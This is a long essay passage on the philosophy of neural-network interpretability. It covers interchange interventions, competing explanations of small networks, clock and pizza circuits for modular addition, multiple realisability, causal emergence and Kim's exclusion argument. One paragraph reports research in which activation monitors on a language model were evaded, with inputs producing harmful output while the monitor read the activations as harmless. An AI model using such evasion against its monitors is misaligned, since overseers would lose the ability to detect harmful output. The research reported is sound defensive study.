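Now take an algorithm that does check this. If the number is odd, it says "yes" only to 3. If the number is even, it says "yes" only to 4. This is a silly method, but it gives the right answer for all four numbers. To align it with the network, we have to find a variable for oddness in the hidden layer and be able to change that variable while the number stays the same. We can do so in three steps:

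1. **Read the variable.** Either neuron alone identifies the number. We can therefore use the first neuron for oddness, by counting 1 and 3 as "odd" and 2 and 4 as "even", and use the second as a record of the number.
2. **Make the swap.** Let the base be 3 and the source 4. If we take the first value from the source and the second from the base, we get (4, 3), which no input produces. The algorithm now treats 3 as even, and since 3 is not 4, it says "no".
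3. **Write the output.** Left alone, the network would answer "yes" to (4, 3), because its first neuron would be at 4. But the map may treat (4, 3) as a code for some other activity that no input produces. We choose (0, 1), which puts the first neuron at 0, and the network says "no".

The same method works for every other combination. These are the answers that the algorithm requires:

| Base number | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
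|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes | no | yes |

In four of the sixteen cases, the base and source are the same, and the map doesn't change the activity. For each of the other twelve, we choose a different unused pattern of activity, with the first neuron at 0 for "no" and at 5 for "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is then 100%, which is supposed to show that the network tests for oddness.

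No linear map could do this. Under a linear map, the first neuron's value moves steadily in one direction or stays constant as the source number rises from 1 to 4, so the answer can change at most once. For a base of 3, the algorithm requires the answer to change three times.

The full proof applies the same idea layer by layer. It gives each coordinate a code that identifies the whole input and any swaps in earlier layers, so every variable can have a coordinate whose code determines its value. The spare coordinate carries this record forward. An unused pattern of activity that produces the required output is always available, because small changes in activity cause only small changes in the output probabilities. If one pattern leads to "Juana", so does a whole region around it. That region contains uncountably many patterns, and the inputs and swaps use only countably many.

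The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting, in which a program memorises its training examples and learns nothing that applies to others.

### Many accounts of a small network

Competing explanations can arise even without such flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could list candidate explanations and test each one.

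They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that do the whole task when everything else is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates so that every neuron's activity fitted its label. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, and 45,543 in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithm to network. One algorithm for this task checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and returns "yes" if both checks succeed. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and returns "yes" if either check succeeds. The researchers tried to match the intermediate variables of each algorithm to groups of neurons. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.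 The researchers had counted 56 possible algorithms for the task and tested only these two on this network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. These figures exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that had to learn several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. This gives some reason to hope that a large model that learns many tasks has fewer competing explanations. But in a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

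Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This seems too strict, because a network can hold the same intermediate result in two places, making both placements correct. Even two different algorithms can be compatible. Setting "at least one input is 1" to false in one algorithm and setting "the first input is 1 but the second is not" to false in another correspond to different interventions on the neurons, and each algorithm can correctly describe the effects of its own interventions. The two explanations conflict only if each presents its algorithm as the only one the network uses.

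### The rock that computes

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem against an early definition of what it means to implement a program, which required only that a system's states follow one another in the right order. Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees, and a program passes through the states "start", "read", "add" and "stop". If we call 10 degrees "start", 11 degrees "read", and so on, then by this definition the rock runs the program, and with other labels it runs a different one.

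David Chalmers replied that the definition ignored causal structure. The state of a computation normally has several components, like the variables of a circuit. Chalmers required that a separate part of the physical system correspond to each component, and that these parts affect one another as the components do. Philosophers who add such conditions usually also require the correspondence to hold in situations that never occur. The rock fails this test because it has only a single temperature, so we cannot change one variable while another stays fixed. We also cannot learn from the labels what would have happened if the program had read a different input.

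Geiger, Harding and Icard consider Sutter and colleagues' theorem a stronger triviality argument because it still holds under these conditions. In the four-number network, oddness and the record of the number have separate coordinates, and the match covers every swap. Chalmers's reply works only if we cannot choose the parts to suit the computation, but an unrestricted map lets us choose them that way.

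The labels on the rock give nobody any control over it, but someone with the table of codes can change the network's answer by changing "oddness". Interventionism requires little more than this kind of control, so Geiger, Harding and Icard treat such cases as they treated the second circuit for comparing pairs, as real implementations that explain poorly. They point out that people often welcome similar theorems, which prove that any agent able to behave in a certain way must have some corresponding structure inside it. Those theorems do not restrict the map between agent and structure either.

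This reply keeps the definition but makes it much less informative. If nearly every large network implements every algorithm for its task, learning that a network implements a particular algorithm adds little to knowing that it gets the answers right. The useful information must then come from whatever distinguishes good maps from bad ones.

### Linear maps, simple maps and new inputs

Most researchers allow only linear maps, relying on the linear representation hypothesis that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activity, such as directions and planes. One reason to believe it is that layers compute weighted sums, so a later layer can easily use whatever a weighted sum can recover. Sutter and colleagues cite contrary evidence from studies in which language models represented the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These examples refute the hypothesis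 only if it requires a single direction for each concept. A circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can swap the whole plane.

Restricting maps in this way assumes an answer to a question the method was supposed to help with. A researcher who tries only linear maps will miss any variable the network encodes non-linearly, but one who tries every map will find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for the mango task because the linear map's score followed the model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this formally. Some linear maps also scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

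Requiring linearity does not guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 perfect matches using whole neurons without any rotation, which is a tighter restriction than linearity.

Another approach is to allow any map but penalise complex ones. This suits the Pythia results, where the untrained model needed a much more complicated map than the trained one. The difference suggests that training put the variable into a more accessible form, which a score of 100% alone would not show. But someone has to decide how much extra accuracy justifies how much extra complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe may memorise answers instead of finding information that the network uses. They proposed limits on how much a probe can memorise, and measures of the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but never settled the matter. Simplicity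 also failed to pick out one explanation for the small networks, and Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different account.

The most promising test is whether an account still works on new inputs. In the main mango experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested each map on new sentences, but the names in them could be familiar, and the untrained model passed. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, even a non-linear map failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, a non-linear map still scored 100%, and a linear one did reasonably well. Apparently, the map for the untrained model depended on the particular names, while the map for the trained model relied on something that applied to names in general.

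The four-number network fails this test too. Given the number 5, it outputs "yes", but the silly algorithm outputs "no", because 5 is odd and is not 3. Amending the algorithm to output "yes" for all odd numbers from 3 upwards and all even numbers from 4 upwards would correct its answers. But the map would still have no codes for swaps that involve 5, and the old codes don't determine the new ones. The ordinary explanation, that the network checks whether the first neuron exceeds 2.5, needs no amendment.

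Geiger, Harding and Icard, who also favour this test, add that we often want to know what a system will do after more training, and that the task rarely has an exact boundary. A map that describes how the system itself works might support such predictions, but a list of exceptions drawn up after the fact almost certainly won't.

This test can reject bad maps, but more than one map may pass it. Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on the new names, and others might have passed. The result also depends on what counts as new. The untrained model passed with new sentences but failed with new names. Maps that pass both tests might still fail on a different grammatical construction.

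### Whether explanations are found or chosen

Realists such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that trained networks contain explanations, which researchers extract. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it serves its purpose, and several explanations can serve the same purpose equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions.

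The experiment with new names supports the realist up to a point. The trained model had something that the untrained model lacked, and its weights determined whether the map would carry over to the new names. Nobody's interests could have changed that result. But the counts for the small networks make it hard to believe that each network has just one explanation. The evidence seems to fit better with a more modest realism, in which the weights rule out many explanations but are still compatible with several.

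We can sometimes choose among those that remain according to our purpose. Critics of alignment methods have pointed out that a swap may change a network's output through a pathway that is normally inactive. In the four-number network, for example, the swap with base 3 and source 4 produces the activity (0, 1), which no input produces. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know why the network normally outputs "yes" for 3, though hardly at all to someone who only wants to control the answer. The thirteen-variable network does not have this problem. The swap in the worked example gave its first hidden layer the values 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces the same values without interference.

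A defender of the one-graph answer can accept all this without adding causal facts to the graph of neurons. The accounts that Méloux and colleagues counted for the small network can all be true together, because each describes the effects of its own interventions on the same neurons. The linked-models answer still needs a limit on the permitted maps. Success on new inputs is a good criterion because the weights determine whether a map succeeds, even though people choose which inputs to try.

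Defenders of the independent-models answer can point out that the detailed graph does not settle that choice, and that several accounts may remain after it is made. But the open question is which true account to prefer, not whether an intervention has a given effect.

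## Different networks trained on one task

Several algorithms can fit one network, and one algorithm might also run in many networks that differ inside, much as people can do the same sum on an abacus or a phone. Philosophers have argued from such cases that psychology and economics need their own laws and explanations, which seems to favour the independent-models answer. Networks that add numbers are a good test of this argument because researchers have trained many hundreds of them on the same task and worked out in detail how some of them add.

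The task is addition modulo a fixed number, where counting restarts from zero at that number. Clock hours add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In the experiments, the modulus is usually a prime, such as 59 or 113. The network receives two numbers as arbitrary symbols and scores every possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest score.

### Clocks and pizzas

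Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, so that each becomes an angle, and then adds the angles. With a modulus of 12 each step is 30 degrees, and the sum 10 + 3 goes like this:

1. **Place the numbers.** Each number becomes the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, or (0, 1).
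2. **Add the angles.** The rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The rule sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees.
3. **Score the answers.** Each possible answer gets the cosine of the angle between its own position and this point. The answer 1 is at 30 degrees and scores 1. Its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

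The lead over the neighbours is small, and with 113 numbers on the circle it would be tiny. The network therefore does the sum on several circles with steps of different sizes and adds up the scores. On a second circle with steps of 150 degrees, for example, the number 1 again scores 1, but 0 and 2 each score −0.87. The total for 1 is then 2, and the next-highest total is 1, for both 3 and 11.

The network for modulus 113 relied on five circles. When Nanda and colleagues ablated, or deliberately removed, the activity belonging to these five, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. When they ablated activity with any other step size, performance improved slightly.

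Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the clock and described another, the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the average of the two points, which lies halfway between them and inside the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the halfway points lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum. These are the results of both methods on a 12-number circle:

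| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.07) |
| 0 + 1 = 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.93, 0.25) |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | (0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0) |

The clock gives the same point whenever the sum is the same, but the pizza gives different points for 10 + 3 and 0 + 1, both on the line at 15 degrees. The pizza fails for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 because the numbers in each pair are opposite each other, so the halfway point is the centre. The pizza's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos((x − y)/2)|, where x and y are the two angles. This factor is 0.97 for 0 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and zero for opposite numbers. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network needs other circles to get those pairs right.

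The two methods also need different operations. The clock multiplies a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer can do this multiplication with attention, which moves information between tokens in proportions that depend on the tokens. The pizza needs only absolute values, which a layer can compute by adding the outputs of two neurons, as the pair-comparison network did to measure a gap. Zhong and colleagues found the clock in a transformer with ordinary attention and the pizza in one whose attention they held constant.

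They then changed the two networks to see how each depended on its circles. With one circle left, the pizza network got 33% of sums right. It got none right for some distances between the two numbers. With three circles, the pizza network got 91% right and the clock network got 100%. The clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers.

### Whether these are two algorithms

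Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, dispute that the networks use different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) accept that clock and pizza circuits differ but regard them as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us replace a sum modulo 12 with sums modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either 3 or 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same is 1, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12.

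A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so the theorem does not help directly. But a neuron can respond to a group of numbers that are close together on one circle, and groups from several circles can together identify the answer. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the circuits differ in kind. They look at the first layer of neurons after attention, before negative values become zero. In this layer each neuron computes approximately cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ), where x and y are the angles of the two numbers and training has fixed φ and ψ. If φ and ψ are equal, we can rewrite this as

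(cos x + cos y) cos φ − (sin x + sin y) sin φ.

The two numbers now affect the neuron only through the expressions in brackets, which are the coordinates of the two points' sum, or twice the pizza's average. If φ and ψ vary independently, the layer keeps the two points separate. In both cases, the layer lacks cos(x + y), which the clock needs.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and found that φ and ψ were usually nearly equal, with both ordinary and constant attention. They also examined a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two quantities accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons that share a circle, as expected from the pizza algorithm. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

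Some of their results don't fit this conclusion well. With ordinary attention, a few neurons in the first layer also respond to x + y. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures tracks whether the output responds the same way to small changes in either number, as it should under the pizza algorithm. On this measure, the groups of networks with ordinary and constant attention differ by about 0.77, on a scale where identical groups differ by 0. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call this difference very strong, yet they also describe the two groups as very close under all metrics.

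Another measure runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.17 for their pizza and 0.85 for their clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied it to networks that add modulo 31 and got between 0.976 and 0.990 every time. A high value is evidence against a pizza but doesn't establish a clock, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found high values in networks that keep the two points separate in their first layer. A good fit to a formula doesn't show which method a network uses either, since terms of the pizza's form explained 81% of the variation in an artificial clock.

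The evidence seems to favour one family of methods whose members differ in degree. The networks with ordinary and constant attention begin in much the same way, and ordinary attention lets some neurons start combining the angles earlier. Whether this counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

The method a network appears to use can also depend on how we label the numbers. Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every possible circle, unlike networks trained to add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) writes each nonzero number as a power of a fixed base and labels it by its exponent. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers then means adding their exponents, and with these labels the network's method looks like a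 clock with few circles.

Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B may provide a clearer case of a different method. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), it uses the same neurons to add hours, months and weekdays. One of these neurons is active for both 06:00 and 16:00, although neither a 12-hour nor a 24-hour clock repeats after ten hours. The model appears to add in tens, as people do on paper. To find the month six months after August, it would then add 8 and 6 to get 14, and need a further step to turn 14 into February.

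### Multiple realisability and its critics

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain cannot be identical to one type of activity in the nervous system, because mammals, reptiles and molluscs can probably all feel pain even though their brains are very different. Jerry Fodor applied the argument to every science above physics. One of his examples was the economic law that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, notes or shells, and these have no interesting physical property in common.

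Fodor argued that reducing economics to physics would require matching each economic kind with a physical kind. But "money" matches only an open-ended list, "coins or notes or shells or …". A list like this cannot appear in a law of physics, so the laws of economics are not laws of physics restated in other words, and economics is in that sense autonomous.

To apply this to the networks, we need a law about modular adders in general. McCracken and colleagues report that the number of circles a network uses grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, whether the network has ordinary attention, constant attention or no attention. This is a better candidate than "increasing one number by 1 increases the answer by 1" because it can't be derived from the definition of addition, while the latter is true of all modular adders only because it restates the task.

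However, networks with one hidden layer and no learned coordinates for the numbers are an exception to the law. They use about half as many circles as the modulus, or 29 circles for a modulus of 59. The law has less autonomy than Fodor had in mind, since the exception depends on how the network is built, and the law itself seems to hold because the neurons in all these networks compute similar waves.

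Jaegwon Kim accepted in 1992 that the list is unfit for laws, but argued that "money" should be equally unfit if it picks out exactly the things on the list. His example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample we have tested was jadeite, we have no reason to expect the same results from nephrite. Kim concluded that a kind whose realisers are very different supports no laws, and that we should look for a separate law for each realiser. Temperature may be a model for this, since physicists identify it with one property in a gas and another in a solid.

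A researcher who had studied only the pizza network might conclude that modular adders are weakest on numbers that are nearly opposite each other. That would be false of the clock network, so, as with jade, a finding about one kind of modular adder may not hold for another. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) relies on a similar idea, that a general mechanism inside a model is what justifies trusting it beyond the cases already tested. But Kim's conclusion is too strong if it rules out laws about anything the realisers have in common. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, and a law about circles can hold for both. Fodor replied to Kim in 1997 that the higher sciences plainly find reliable laws about multiply realised kinds, even if nobody can explain why.

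Lawrence Shapiro questioned whether the realisers differ in a way that matters. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove the cork in the same way, so the difference in material is irrelevant. A corkscrew with two levers and one with a simple pull are better candidates for multiple realisation. Shapiro argued that if two realisers work in the same way, this is not really multiple realisation, and if they work in very different ways, they may share only trivial laws.

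Thomas Polger, later writing with Shapiro, made the test more exact. The realisers must belong to the same kind in the higher-level science but to different kinds in the lower-level one. The differences between them must also contribute to what makes them the same at the higher level, and must exceed the ordinary variation among members of a kind. By this standard, human brains of slightly different sizes don't count as different realisers of memory.

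The clock and the pizza are a borderline case of different realisers. Removing circles affected the two networks differently, so they differ in how they add. But Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention vary a great deal among themselves and overlap with constant-attention networks on both of Zhong and colleagues' measures. The difference may therefore be little more than ordinary variation. Llama's method of adding months is a stronger candidate for a different realiser, because it uses no circle of twelve.

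Even a clear case of multiple realisation would not establish the independent-models answer. Suppose a clock network and a pizza network both have an exact map to the same coarse model, "add a and b modulo 59". Neither graph alone contains the law that covers both networks. But, as with the pair-comparison network, each network's graph and map still determine what an intervention on the sum would do. Fodor showed at most that the higher sciences need their own vocabulary for general laws, which is compatible with the view that a single detailed graph determines each system's causal truths.

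### When other parts of the network compensate

A single network can also produce the same output in different ways. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall in a version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the right answer, then removed that layer and ran the rest of the network without it. Removing some layers with large contributions changed the answer little, because later layers compensated. They typically restored about 70% of the original output.

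The weights did not change, so the network had not learned anything in the meantime. It was also trained without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and so encourages backups. Ordinary training is apparently enough to produce backups.

Ablation tests can underestimate a layer's causal effect, because later layers may compensate when it is removed. Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. If later layers add 7 extra points when it is missing, the score drops by only 3, and a researcher who looks only at the drop would underestimate the layer's effect by 70%. If later layers compensated completely, the researcher would think the layer did nothing, even though it adds 10 points in the intact network.

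Researchers can get around this by holding the later layers at their usual values while they remove the layer, and the score then drops by 10. They can also remove the suspected backups at the same time. A drop of 3 and a drop of 10 are both correct measurements. Someone planning to remove the layer from a working system needs to know the smaller drop, while the larger is more useful for explaining how the intact network produced its answer. Both numbers come from the same graph, so there is only one causal structure here.

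Nanda and colleagues found no such compensation. When they removed the five circles, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Zhong and colleagues did find something like a backup in their pizza network. Besides the three main circles, it had three others, on which numbers that were nearly opposite on a main circle were close together. These would have been ideal for the sums that the main circles got wrong, but on their own they were only about 17% accurate, and they made little difference to the finished network. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles mattered early in training and much less later.

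A backup layer that does the same thing as the missing layer in the same way is a duplicate, not a different realiser in Shapiro's sense. Bailey and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence that one network can produce the same behaviour from different internal states. They attacked monitors that read a language model's activations to detect harmful output, searching for inputs that led to harmful output while the monitor classified the activations as harmless. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors detected almost none of them. When the researchers retrained a monitor on earlier attacks, they could still find new ones, and they repeated this more than 70 times.

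But a monitor, like a probe, may read a pattern that plays no part in causing the output, and an attack could remove that pattern without changing the cause. The attacks therefore show that many activation patterns can lead to harmful output, but not that the network has many mechanisms for producing it.

### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

In the dispute about clocks and pizzas, researchers first had to understand both networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether two networks share an interpretation without knowing what it is. An interpretation here is an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

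It is impossible to examine every such network, so the method uses a sample:

1. **Make variants.** The researcher changes parts of each network that don't affect how it does the task. The variants should then have the same interpretation as the original.
2. **Compare representations.** The researcher takes two variants of the first network and one of the second, and checks which pair has more similar activity. Two sets of activity count as similar if a linear map can convert each into the other with little error.
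3. **Count.** The researcher repeats this many times, and does the same with the two networks' roles reversed.

A variant of the first network should be closer to its sibling only about half the time if the networks share an interpretation, and almost always if they don't. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is 1 when the sibling is closer in half the comparisons and 0 when it is closer in all of them. If the sibling is closer in 140 of 200 comparisons, congruity is 0.6.

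Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count how often numbers appear, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The method therefore measures the degree of similarity, which suits cases like the clock and pizza better than a yes or no.

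They then used a language-model task similar to the one about who received the mango. Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family perform this task with one circuit and models in the Pythia family with another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. The results also suggest that Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights share an interpretation, so a researcher might study the small one to understand the large one. Some exceptions remained unexplained, such as higher congruity between the smaller Pythia models and certain GPT-2 models.

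Earlier results show two weaknesses in the method. First, researchers must know which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. If they use ablation to find them, other parts may compensate for the loss of an important part and make it look irrelevant. Second, the method compares networks using linear maps, so two networks may appear to have different interpretations when they store the same variable, one linearly and the other non-linearly.

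Sun and Toneva argue that equivalence between algorithms leads to absurd results unless we first fix the level of detail. The clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm and a lookup table are all equivalent at the level of "add modulo 59", but almost no two trained networks are equivalent if we compare their individual weights.

### Whether a coarse cause can be stronger

So far the coarse description has at best matched the detailed one or been more general. Erik Hoel claims that it can also describe stronger causes. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) uses the example of a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for this reading, but the exact positions and speeds of the air molecules were not, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

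Hoel and colleagues first developed this idea in 2013 with a measure called effective information. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and look at the state that follows. Effective information is our uncertainty about the next state when we don't know which state we set, minus our average uncertainty when we do. Uncertainty is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and three have log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

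A hypothetical system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three states at random, each with probability one third. If it starts in state 4, it stays there.

- **Fine grain.** If we set the system to each of the four states equally often, all four are equally likely to come next, so the overall uncertainty is 2 bits. Three quarters of the time we start from a shuffling state, and 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain. Effective information is 2 − ¾ × 1.58, or about 0.81 bits.
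- **Coarse grain.** Now merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a state A and rename state 4 as B. A always leads to A and B always leads to B. The overall uncertainty is 1 bit and none remains after we know the intervention, so effective information is 1 bit.

The coarse description has more effective information than the fine one, despite containing less detail. Hoel compares this to a code that protects a message from noise. The coarse description merges states that the system moves among at random, which removes that randomness from the description.

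Critics object to the equal weighting of interventions. At the fine grain we set the system to state 4 a quarter of the time, but at the coarse grain we set it to B, which is the same state, half the time. To make the comparison fair, we can give state 4 a weight of one half and each of the others one sixth. The overall uncertainty at the fine grain is then 1.79 bits, and the average uncertainty that remains once we know the intervention is ½ × 1.58, or 0.79 bits. Effective information is therefore exactly 1 bit, the same as at the coarse grain.

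This result holds generally. When the interventions are the same at both grains, the coarse states only summarise the fine ones, so they cannot contain more information. The gain of 0.19 bits therefore comes entirely from changing how often we make each intervention. Effective information, like Asiaee's accuracy scores, depends on the mix of interventions.

In the 2025 version of the theory, Hoel acknowledges this criticism and replaces effective information with two more basic quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability of the effect given the cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect occurs without it. Hoel argues that measures of causation from many fields combine these two. The score of a description is its average sufficiency plus its average necessity, minus 1. For the four-state system, the definitions give these values:

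| Description | Sufficiency | Necessity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Fine, weights matched to the coarse grain | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Coarse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hoel still weights all states equally at each grain, so part of the coarse grain's advantage still depends on the weights. But matching the weights now reduces the advantage from 0.67 to 0.40 instead of removing it, so the new theory at least partly resolves the objection in this example.

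The rest of the coarse description's advantage comes from only having to predict that one of states 1, 2 and 3 comes next, while the fine description has to predict which one. The fine description also predicts with certainty that one of the three comes next. The claim that A leads to A may describe a stronger causal relation than any claim about state 1, but we can derive it from the fine description by adding three probabilities.

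Hoel's theory also divides the credit among several grains. It follows a path from the finest description to a coarse one and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score from 0.33 to 0.52, so the middle description gets credit for 0.19. Adding state 3 then raises the score to 1. But nothing in the system distinguishes the pair 1 and 2 from the pair 2 and 3, which would have earned the same credit on a different path, so this credit is hard to see as a fact about the system's causal structure.

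In a trained network with fixed weights, the input fully determines the activations, so their sufficiency is already 1. A coarse description could have an advantage only in necessity. In the pair-comparison network, for example, it was necessary that the first pair differ, but either of the two neural patterns for "different" would have been enough. This is a good reason to cite the coarse cause in an explanation, but the detailed graph already contains the fact that both patterns have the same effect.

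Whether the coarse description is better depends on what we measure. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that different measures of emergence can rank the same system differently. When they reduced two networks of 450 nodes to 9 communities each, three measures of how closely the nodes are connected all rose in one network and all fell in the other. They conclude that any claim of emergence must specify how states are merged and which property improves. They leave each scientific community to decide which properties matter most, though a defender of independent models might say that some matter more than others as a fact about causation.

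## Whether a represented concept or its neurons cause the output

Hoel can compare the strength of coarse and fine causes only if coarse variables can be causes. A well-known argument in the philosophy of mind is that they can't be, because if the neurons are enough to produce an effect, the concept they carry plays no part in causing it. Language models are a good place to test this argument, because researchers can change what looks like a concept and see exactly which activations they changed.

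### A direction for sentiment

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied how models represent sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. They wrote short film reviews that break off just before the verdict, so the model has to supply a word such as "great" or "terrible". They used five methods to find a direction in the activations that separates positive from negative adjectives. The simplest subtracts the average activation on negative adjectives from the average on positive ones. In GPT-2 Small, the five methods produced similar directions.

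The causal test was an interchange intervention (often called patching) that replaced only the model's activation along the direction, using the value from a matching review of the opposite sentiment. The effect is measured by how far the gap between the scores of the positive and negative words moves, as a percentage of how far it moves when the whole review changes. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, the difference of averages moved the gap by 74%, and a random direction moved it by 0.4%. The direction that distributed alignment search found moved it by 110% and reversed every verdict, but on real reviews it moved the gap by 47% and reversed 53.5% of the verdicts.

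More recent models also have such a direction, but it accounts for less of their activity than early results might suggest. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, a good and a bad outcome. The researchers had each version written in eight ways, including formally, casually and for children. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference in activity between good and bad outcomes pointed in almost the same direction for new events as for the original ones. But for a single pair of texts, this direction captured only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Much of the rest depended on tone and audience. Steering Llama along the tone part changed the tone of its text, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of cases.

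These results make sentiment look like a cause of what the model writes. But every experiment that changed the sentiment also changed neurons.

### The exclusion argument

The best-known form of the argument comes from Jaegwon Kim. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the version in his 2005 book, which concerns minds and brains, but a layer of two neurons is enough to apply it. Let their activations be a and b, and let the sentiment s be a + b. Let y be the score of "great" minus the score of "terrible", with y = 2a + 2b. A favourable review puts a at 3 and b at 1, so s is 4 and y is 8. The argument then has four premises:

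1. **Supervenience.** s cannot change unless a or b changes.
2. **Non-identity.** s is not the same thing as a particular pair of activations, since 3 and 1, 4 and 0, and 0 and 4 all make s equal to 4.
3. **Closure.** Every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Given the weights, a being 3 and b being 1 is sufficient for y being 8.
4. **Exclusion.** An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two stones hit a window together and either would have broken it.

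Kim thought it implausible that every effect of a mental state is overdetermined. If that is right, s does not cause y.

Closure is a substantial assumption about brains, but anyone with the weights can confirm it for a network by repeating the calculation. Exclusion is easier to doubt. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim never gives a precise account of overdetermination, and the example of the stones depends on each stone being able to hit the window without the other. But if a is 3 and b is 1, s must be 4, so counting s as a cause too doesn't require a coincidence.

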